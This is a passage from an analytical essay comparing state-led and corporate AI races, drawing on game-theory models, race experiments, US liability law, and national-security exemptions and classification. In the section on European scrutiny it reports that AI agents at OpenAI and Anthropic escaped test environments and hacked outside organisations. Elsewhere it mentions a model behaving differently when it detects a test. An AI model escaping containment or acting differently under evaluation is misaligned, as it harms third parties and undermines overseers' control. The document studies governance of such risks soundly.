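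Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, secrecy is a serious disadvantage of a state-led race, because a state project need not release anything, while companies' releases show rivals roughly how far they have progressed, though with a delay. The model also fits AI better than a model of a single decision would, because developers advance in many steps and can change speed after each one. Its conclusion about secrecy probably deserves more weight than the hope that concealment will prevent a final sprint.

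### Experiments on race games

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race game in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

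Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The researchers set the maximum chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The two main predictions failed. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players reacted to each other. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this result was only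 just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The copying result fits the models in which one competitor's shortcuts lead to another's. But the experiment provides little evidence about states and companies. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no shared catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the number of rivals and the prize the same, and nobody played a government.

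In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have developed since 2019, participants act as political leaders and company executives. Its developers reported that a race usually starts between the companies, which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). This suggests that corporate rivalry may arise more readily than other kinds, since players could choose their rivalries. However, the game is not a controlled experiment, and its designers decided what each role could do and gain.

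### How well the models fit states and companies

A state might have a larger lead over its rival than a company does, because it can pool a whole country's talent and chips. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always improves safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and choose when to deploy a risky technology, and finds that a larger lead can increase the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard doesn't take the risk. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will deploy something dangerous because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. A merger that moved the United States from slightly ahead of China to clearly ahead might therefore make China more reckless, unless the lead became so large that China gave up.

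In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors also find it easier to pace themselves if they care more about the distant future or count harm to the rest of society. Both should favour a state, which expects to exist for centuries and has citizens to protect. In practice, that depends on who is in charge, because a president with two years left in office may have a shorter time horizon than a founder who controls their company for life.

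The models also differ on whether competition always makes developers move faster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy AI too early, but may also deploy it too late because each would rather wait and learn from the others' mistakes. A race to the bottom is more likely when firms use similar technology. Secret state programmes would have less reason to wait, because they try to hide the accidents their rivals could learn from.

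The two races may differ most in who can stop them. Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a rule that binds everyone works much better. A government can impose such a rule on all the companies in its territory, but no authority can impose one on two rival states, so they would need a treaty and some way to check compliance. States have more experience than companies of negotiating treaties about dangerous technology, though they are most likely to need one when trust between them is lowest.

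Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that a race between states is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. In their illustration of the dilemma, each state gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it alone races and 0 if it alone holds back. They object that this model treats the rival's decision as fixed, when a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could help turn China into the hostile rival that would justify such a programme.

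It would also be wrong to assume that companies' enmity is purely commercial. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". OpenAI has argued that some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China. If executives believe this, the corporate race combines the enmity of a state-led race with a larger number of competitors. If they say it mainly to avoid regulation, their enmity may still be purely commercial, but the argument could deprive the corporate race of its main safety advantage, a government able to slow every company at once.

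## Liability, market penalties and who bears the loss

Belfield expected a state to take more care than a company because more of the harm from an accident would fall on the state. Economists who study accident law have found that people take less care when they would pay for only part of the harm they cause. This supports Belfield if a state acts as a single decision-maker. But in practice, officials decide whether to delay a training run, and they would personally pay for almost none of the damage.

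### The judgment-proof problem

Shareholders have *limited liability*. If their company can't pay its debts, they lose the value of their shares, but creditors and accident victims can't take their homes or savings. This makes it easier to raise money for risky ventures. It also means victims can collect no more than the company's assets and insurance, however much harm it did.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that injurers have less reason to be careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm like one that does $30,000, since either would take everything. This *judgment-proof problem* leads injurers to take too little care, and also to take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100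 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spends too little on safety.

In his model, the best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the harm an accident would do. An injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L*, and who is indifferent to risk, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none.

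### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend $20 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. This lowers the expected harm by $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), so the precaution is worth buying for anyone who would bear at least 20% of the harm.

| Decision-maker | Share of the harm that counts | Expected saving | Buys the $20 billion precaution? |
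|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 100% | $100 billion | Yes |
| Company worth $500 billion | 5% | $5 billion | No |
| State | 30% | $30 billion | Yes |
| Officials who give national losses half weight | 15% | $15 billion | No |

The company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so it skips the precaution. It would have to be worth $2 trillion for the precaution to make financial sense. A few technology companies are worth more than that, so an AI developer inside one of them has more to lose than an independent one, unless the parent has set it up as a separate company to protect its other assets.

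The state buys the precaution because 30% of the harm would fall on its own citizens and economy. But the officials in charge might give the nation's losses only half weight while counting the full cost of the precaution, which comes out of their budget and schedule. They would then act as if the state's share of the harm were 15%, and skip the precaution. They would still be more careful than the company, since they would buy a precaution that cost $10 billion and the company would not.

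In a race, a precaution that delays the project also raises the risk of losing. Suppose the delay lowers the state's chance of beating its rival by five percentage points, and that the precaution would otherwise leave the state $10 billion better off. Even a state that gives its losses full weight would then skip the precaution if winning were worth more than $200 billion to it. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage would probably value winning far more than that.

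The state can even be less careful than the company. This could happen with a cheaper precaution that costs $2 billion but has the same effects on safety and speed. For a company that would gain an extra $40 billion by finishing first, the delay costs another $2 billion. The total of $4 billion is less than the $5 billion the precaution saves, so the company buys it. For a state that values finishing first at $1 trillion, the delay alone costs $50 billion, which is more than the $30 billion the precaution saves, so the state skips it. The company would also skip it if finishing first were worth more than $60 billion.

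These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival would cause the same disaster anyway. But it shows that a state with six times as much to lose as a company can still take fewer precautions if its prize is 25 times as big.

### Why the nation's loss is not the official's loss

Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argued that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. If he is right, a huge bill for damages might not make officials careful, because taxpayers would pay it. A president who approves a risky training run might also leave office before the harm appears, whereas losing the AI race could end a career immediately. In a large programme, blame would be spread among everyone who set the deadline, wrote the tests, judged the results and signed the approval.

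American law protects federal officials almost completely from paying for injuries they cause at work. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a legal overview for Congress, explain that federal employees are immune from ordinary injury claims for what they do on the job, so the victim has to sue the United States instead. If the victim wins, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, and the government can't recover it from the employee at fault. The government paid about $525 million under the Act in the 2022 fiscal year, a tiny fraction of federal spending.

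Company executives don't bear all of their company's losses, and they can sell shares or change jobs before a hidden risk comes to light. Still, a founder who keeps most of their wealth in company shares would lose most of it if an accident bankrupted the company. No official has a comparable financial stake in a government project.

### What victims can recover in the United States

Under the rule of *sovereign immunity*, people can sue a state only where it has consented. Until 1946, someone injured by a US federal employee usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill to compensate them. The Federal Tort Claims Act then allowed people to sue the United States much as they would sue a private employer, but its exceptions would cover much of what a government AI project does.

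The broadest exception is for *discretionary functions*. It bars a claim if no federal statute, regulation or policy dictated what officials had to do and their choice was of a kind that involves public policy, even if they abused their discretion. For example, a federal prisoner stabbed by gang members could not sue over the decision to house him with them, because the rules allowed officials to separate prisoners but did not require it. The government has also used this exception to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and the herbicide Agent Orange.

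A decision to continue a training run after an ambiguous safety test would probably count as discretionary. But if the project's own policy required training to stop at a certain test result, the exception would not cover officials who continued anyway. Fixed thresholds like those Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would therefore help victims in court. This also gives a government that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to write its safety rules as loose guidelines.

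Other limits matter most for large accidents. Victims can't recover punitive damages from the United States or rely on *strict liability*, which makes someone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, where 70% of the harm in the example would occur.

Members of the armed forces have even less protection. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. One rejected claim came from a soldier who said an army surgeon had left a towel in his stomach. In November 2025 the Court declined to reconsider the rule in *Beck v. United States*, a case in which a civilian government employee driving a government vehicle had struck and killed an air force sergeant. Justice Thomas (2025), dissenting, criticised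 the lower courts' "expansive reading" of the doctrine. Soldiers injured while testing or using a dangerous AI system probably couldn't sue either.

### Contractors in a hybrid programme

The companies in a hybrid programme can sometimes share the state's protection. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly. He said that it opened outwards, so water pressure made it useless when submerged, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

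The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The Court reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. It added that if contractors were liable, they would raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, so the government would end up paying.

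Justice Brennan objected that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to spot the defect. The defence would apply even if the government had never weighed safety against other goals, as long as the contractor had missed the problem too. This is a particular concern for AI because many of the hazards are still undiscovered. A contractor has a reason to report known dangers, but the defence gives it no reason to look for more.

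The U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor at an American base in Afghanistan had built a bomb and killed five people with it. The army put most of the blame on Fluor for failing to supervise him as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier sue, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what it is being sued for.

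An AI company that ignored the government's instructions on containment would therefore be liable. It might also be liable if the contract specified what a model must be able to do but not how to train it. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can still include any safety features that state law requires. A company that followed detailed government instructions would have a much stronger defence, so contractors in a hybrid programme face less risk of liability the more closely the state directs their work.

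### Who would notice a rare risk?

A company also answers to customers, investors, lenders, insurers and staff. A state programme mostly lacks these pressures, but they make a company safer only if people can detect a small chance of catastrophe as well as everyday faults.

Customers can spot everyday faults, such as wrong answers and outages, and switch to another model. But a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster looks the same to them as one with a 1% chance, because both will probably work without incident.

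Investors react to accidents largely according to what the law makes the company pay. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how companies' share prices moved over two days around the first press report of an environmental violation. They examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary under the same title. The companies lost significant value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, so investors apparently did not expect them to lose much business as well. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and again found no significant loss of reputation on average in more recent data.

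Accounting fraud has a very different effect from pollution. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies that had misstated their finances lost more than 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. This is likely because fraud harms investors and others who do business with the company, and they can demand better terms or leave. Pollution mostly harms strangers. An AI accident might harm both groups, but a catastrophe would mainly harm people who had never dealt with the developer, so the pollution studies are probably the better guide. They suggest that companies have little to fear from investors over such harm unless the law makes them pay for it. Since a share price can't fall below zero, investors have no more reason than the company itself to worry about harm beyond what it can pay.

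Lenders worry more than shareholders about bankruptcy, because they don't share in the profits if a gamble succeeds. But they can't lose more than they lent, and secured lenders normally collect before accident victims do. So it makes no difference to them whether an accident that bankrupts the company does $1 trillion of harm or $10 trillion.

Insurers specialize in pricing rare losses, so they should respond best to a small chance of disaster. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it, so an insured company would spend $20 billion on the precaution to save $100 billion on the premium. But the company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover harm that it would otherwise leave to the victims, and no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

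Employees can see hazards that outsiders can't, and those with rare skills can leave for a rival. The risk of losing them could be a strong check on a company, but only if they are willing to leave. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, for example, has stayed despite his high estimate of the danger. In a single national project, employees who objected would have no domestic rival to join.

In a hybrid programme, the contractors still have investors and lenders, but those backers have much less to worry about if the government is the main customer and also promises to cover accident claims.

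### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to change liability law so that companies take account of disasters they could never pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that under current negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers know that its safeguards probably won't hold. Weil would instead apply strict liability, as American law does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

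Shavell's model provides an argument against this, because negligence law can give a company that couldn't pay for all the harm a stronger incentive than strict liability does. Taking proper care frees the company from liability altogether. Suppose the precaution in the example cost $8 billion and a court would treat it as proper care. Without it, the company faces a 2% chance of losing $500 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion. Under negligence law, spending the $8 billion removes that risk. Under strict liability, the company would still face a 1% chance of losing the $500 billion, for a total expected cost of $13 billion, so it would skip the precaution. But negligence law works this way only if courts know what proper care is, and Weil's main point is that nobody knows this for advanced AI. Strict liability at least gives developers a reason to look for better precautions than the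 standard ones.

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil adds two further measures. The first is compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough, or persuaded investors to put up the money instead. But Shavell found that compulsory insurance can backfire if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. An electricity company with $200 million of its own at stake might train its operators well, but once it has a $1 billion policy it might cut training, since the insurer can't check it. Insurers would need reliable tests of how dangerous a model is, and Weil acknowledges that these still require much research.

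Weil's other measure is to award punitive damages after near misses. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million, so the developer would pay for the risk it had taken even though the catastrophe never happened.

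American courts would probably resist such an award. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times the actual harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

The scheme also needs enough near misses. If there were 1,000 for every $10 trillion catastrophe, an award of $10 billion for each would cover the risk, and a company worth $500 billion could pay it. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepted that this could happen in a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants awards to be larger the more that preventing that kind of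 accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

In 2026, legislators were considering proposals both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a model state bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer would qualify for this protection only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). If investors react mainly to legal penalties, such a law would remove much of the financial pressure on companies to prevent catastrophes.

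### Elections, legislatures and audits

Weil thinks liability, including the rules he proposes, would be ineffective if the state took over the most dangerous AI systems. He argues that even a government that gave up its immunity would be run by officials who care more about politics than about damages.

Voters can remove a government after an accident, and legislators can investigate a programme, cut its budget or change the law. Unlike damages, these sanctions don't depend on how much money anyone has. Court judgments can also embarrass a government. An appeals court upheld an award of more than $100 million against the United States after FBI misconduct put innocent men in prison.

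But voters, much like customers, have difficulty seeing rare risks. They can punish a government for a disaster but are unlikely to reward it for a delay that prevented one. Legislatures can also be very slow. From 1953 to 1987, people at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, were exposed to contaminated water. In 2022, 35 years after that period ended, Congress gave them, including veterans, a special right to sue. This helped the victims but came far too late to influence the officials who had run the base.

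Audits are more promising, because an auditor can check precautions before anything goes wrong. Safety regulators can do the same, and Shavell lists regulation among the remedies for companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might do. Either could work for a state programme as well as a company, if the inspectors have the expertise to judge the work and the legal authority to see it.

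## National-security exemptions and classification

A regulator can restrain a dangerous programme only if it has authority over the programme and can find out what happens inside it. A *national-security exemption* removes that authority by freeing military or intelligence activity from a law that binds others. *Classification* legally restricts information to cleared people who need it, which keeps the regulator from finding out what happens inside. A programme can have one without the other, since a secret laboratory can admit inspectors who hold the right clearances, and an exempt one can publish its accidents. A state-led race would probably have both, and a hybrid programme would extend at least some of each to its contractors.

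### Exemptions in European law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2 Scope*, as amended in 2026). The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers armies and spy agencies as well as the companies that work for them.

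The scope of the exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". Recital 24, an explanatory note attached to the Act, addresses mixed uses. If a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the Act covers it. If an army's system later goes to the police, the police must make sure it complies. But if an army adapts a civilian system for war, the Act doesn't cover that use. In a hybrid programme, the Act could therefore cover the public version of a model but not the version in a defence ministry's data centre, even if both came from the same training run.

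The EU AI Act exempts military AI on the grounds that international law is a better framework for it, especially where it involves lethal force, and that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Neither reason implies that military AI needs fewer precautions. International law restricts how armies use their weapons, but no treaty yet sets standards for containing an AI model during training.

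The exemption may have a gap. It refers to "AI systems", while the Act's rules for the most powerful AI apply to "general-purpose AI models". A neighbouring clause on scientific research mentions both, so a lawyer could argue that the security exemption does not cover models. This would probably make little difference to a state project, because the Act covers a general-purpose model only once its provider places it on the EU market, and a government that trained a model for its own use might never do so.

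The exemption may also be broader than EU law allows. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the general exception for national security covers only purely governmental activities (Vogiatzoglou, 2024, *The AI Act National Security Exception*). A similar ruling on the Act could bring contractors back under it and leave state laboratories exempt, so a hybrid programme would face more outside scrutiny than a fully state-owned one. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies would find it profitable to build separate systems just for security agencies. That may be true of border surveillance software, but a government racing to build AGI could pay enough to make it profitable.

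The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other companies, a government may choose different measures. In ordinary matters, the treaty therefore sets stricter requirements for states than for companies.

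The reverse is true for security work. Under Article 3(4), "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a government also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report limits this second exception to security purposes, so the treaty still covers a system's civilian uses. The drafters took the defence wording from the Council's founding statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work.

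Human rights law would still apply to a military AI project, but courts mostly enforce it after the harm, which is too late to stop a training run. In 2004, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to prevent a methane explosion that had killed 39 people at a rubbish tip 11 years earlier.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier AI, but California and New York have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

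These duties don't fit a federal programme. The law defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and American courts usually presume that "person" doesn't include the government. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a federal laboratory has a budget rather than revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

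Even if California removed all these limits, the law couldn't bind a federal agency, because under the US Constitution a state can't regulate the federal government without clear permission from Congress. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky couldn't require federal installations, including a uranium-enrichment plant, to obtain state air-pollution permits.

New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers a "person" who has trained a frontier model, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A model in a federal data centre in New York would meet the geographic requirement, but the state would still need permission from Congress to regulate it.

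SB 53 would probably still apply, however, to a contractor that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon. A company is a "person" whoever its customer is, and states may generally regulate federal contractors if they treat them no worse than other businesses. But the company could leave the government's lawful activity out of its risk assessment. It could also black out anything in its published reports that would endanger national security or break federal secrecy law, so California could be unable to read a document it has authority over.

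### Two companies under European scrutiny

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act against such companies. Fortune reported that the office was hiring 38 more people, could interview company staff during investigations, and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

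The companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

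On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations might open that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

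The companies may still avoid liability under a different exemption. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", and real organisations were hacked. But it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

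This is a serious weakness in the regulation of companies, because some of the worst dangers arise before release. But the Commission could still demand answers from two foreign companies and reject their first replies as inadequate. If agents had broken out in the same way at a European defence ministry's laboratory, the AI Office would have had no such power. The public might also never have heard about it, whereas both companies disclosed their incidents.

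### How American weapons plants lost an exemption

National-security exemptions can end even after lasting for decades. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both made American nuclear weapons and set the safety rules for making them. When Congress split the commission in the 1970s, civilian reactors got an independent regulator, but the weapons plants continued to regulate themselves under an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

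One of these plants was Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used huge quantities of mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to prepare lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, after a small local newspaper asked for the records, the Energy Department released a 1977 report showing that the plant had lost or couldn't account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Some of it had run into a creek that flows through the town.

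Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department. The department argued that its powers under the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from a 1976 federal law on hazardous waste. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge in Tennessee held that applying the waste law to ordinary hazardous waste was compatible with the Atomic Energy Act, and that the plant had also broken the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without the necessary permits.

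The ruling gave outside regulators authority over the plants' waste but little power to punish violations. Ohio had sued over a uranium plant at Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that Congress had not clearly consented to fines for the government's past violations. Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous-waste law and required the EPA to inspect their waste sites every year. The act also required the Energy Department to list its waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous and plan how to treat it, but gave the department three years before it could be fined for storing such waste illegally.

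It therefore took nearly half a century to end even part of the exemption. The 1992 Act covers hazardous waste, but the Energy Department still sets the nuclear safety rules for its own weapons plants, and the outside board that monitors them can only make recommendations. The president can also exempt a federal site from the waste law for a year at a time if that is in the "paramount interest" of the country.

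In 1995, President Clinton exempted a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, from environmental requirements that would have revealed classified information. Former workers and their families had sued, claiming that the base burned toxic waste in open pits and made them ill. The exemption did not allow the base to pollute, but it kept the EPA's findings about the base from the public. The courts dismissed the lawsuits because trying them would have exposed state secrets.

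The timing of *LEAF v. Hodel* undermines the argument that outside regulation would slow a country down too much during a race. The judge ruled in 1984, during a large American nuclear build-up, and the Y-12 plant went on making weapons parts. But the plaintiffs had advantages that critics of a secret AI project would lack. A federal law on hazardous waste already existed, so they only had to show that it applied to the plant. Mercury also leaves traces in creeks, which outsiders can test. A model that behaved dangerously inside a closed data centre might leave no evidence that outsiders could examine.

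### Compartments and need-to-know

The American system has three levels of classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret is for information whose disclosure could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. To see a particular piece of classified information, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a *need-to-know*, which means that someone in authority has decided that their job requires it.

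For the most sensitive work, the government adds *compartments*, each with its own list of approved people. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance might not know that a neighboring compartment exists. Compartments limit how much one spy can steal, but also how much engineers can learn from each other's mistakes.

The physicist Richard Feynman described an example from the Manhattan Project in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). To preserve secrecy, the army had told staff at the Oak Ridge uranium enrichment plant little about what the uranium was for or how a bomb worked. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, saw workers handling tanks of uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons down, so a chain reaction in water needs much less enriched uranium than a bomb does. The plant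 was heading for a nuclear accident, and secrecy rules separated its staff from the people who understood the danger.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, had told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed, and the engineers redesigned their procedures. The government relaxed its secrecy quickly once someone with authority asked. But it was partly luck that anyone asked, because people at the plant couldn't request information they didn't know existed.

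AI developers could easily have the same problem. If ten cleared teams use the same faulty containment software and never share what they learn, each may fix it only after its own model escapes. One team might discover that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but put this in a report that the designers of another team's tests can't read. The separate risk-assessment team that Hastings-Woodhouse wants would need access to every compartment, and security officers try to avoid creating groups with such broad access.

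Companies also restrict information internally, especially about unreleased models. But their engineers can usually read rivals' published research, attend the same conferences, and take general knowledge with them when they change jobs. Staff on classified projects have much less freedom to do these things.

### The crash report in United States v. Reynolds

Secrecy also affects what courts can learn after an accident. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the air force's accident report.

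The air force refused, saying that the flight was on a highly secret mission and that releasing the report would harm national security. The trial judge offered to read the report privately to decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused that too, he treated the government's negligence as proven and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed this decision six to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), holding that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a court shouldn't insist on seeing the document, even in private. The justices ruled without reading the report. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

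In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found the declassified report online. It showed that the plane had not been safe to fly and that the air force had failed to fit heat shields, which its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to get out in an emergency. The report didn't describe how the secret equipment worked.

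The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the air force had deceived them. A federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the air force might have been worried about revealing details of the mission and the B-29, some of which did appear in the report and might have seemed sensitive around 1950. The air force may not have been lying, but its secrecy still hid a safety failure from the people it had hurt and from every judge who heard the case.

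*Reynolds* is famous because the report eventually came out, so the case doesn't show that most state secrets are hidden blunders. Nobody outside the government can estimate how many are. But an AI project could claim secrecy more easily than the air force did, because an honest report on how a model escaped would have to describe the model's abilities and its containment, and both would probably be real secrets.

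Contractors can benefit from the state secrets privilege too. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. A sailor's family sued General Dynamics and other companies, alleging that the ship's defensive gun system was defective. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the family couldn't prove it without secret information about the weapon. The *Boyle* defence requires a contractor to show that the government approved its design, but the privilege can end a case before a court examines the design at all.

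### Secret tests for frontier models

In 2026 the American government began bringing tests of privately built AI models into this system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models perform cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

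Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also reported the classified benchmark. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but don't have to, so a company might not know how close its next model is to the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials later raise it because too many American models have crossed it.

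The NSA probably has more hacking experience than any other American agency, so it should recognise a dangerous capability. But its job includes hacking foreign computers, so it might regard a model that is very good at this as an asset. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

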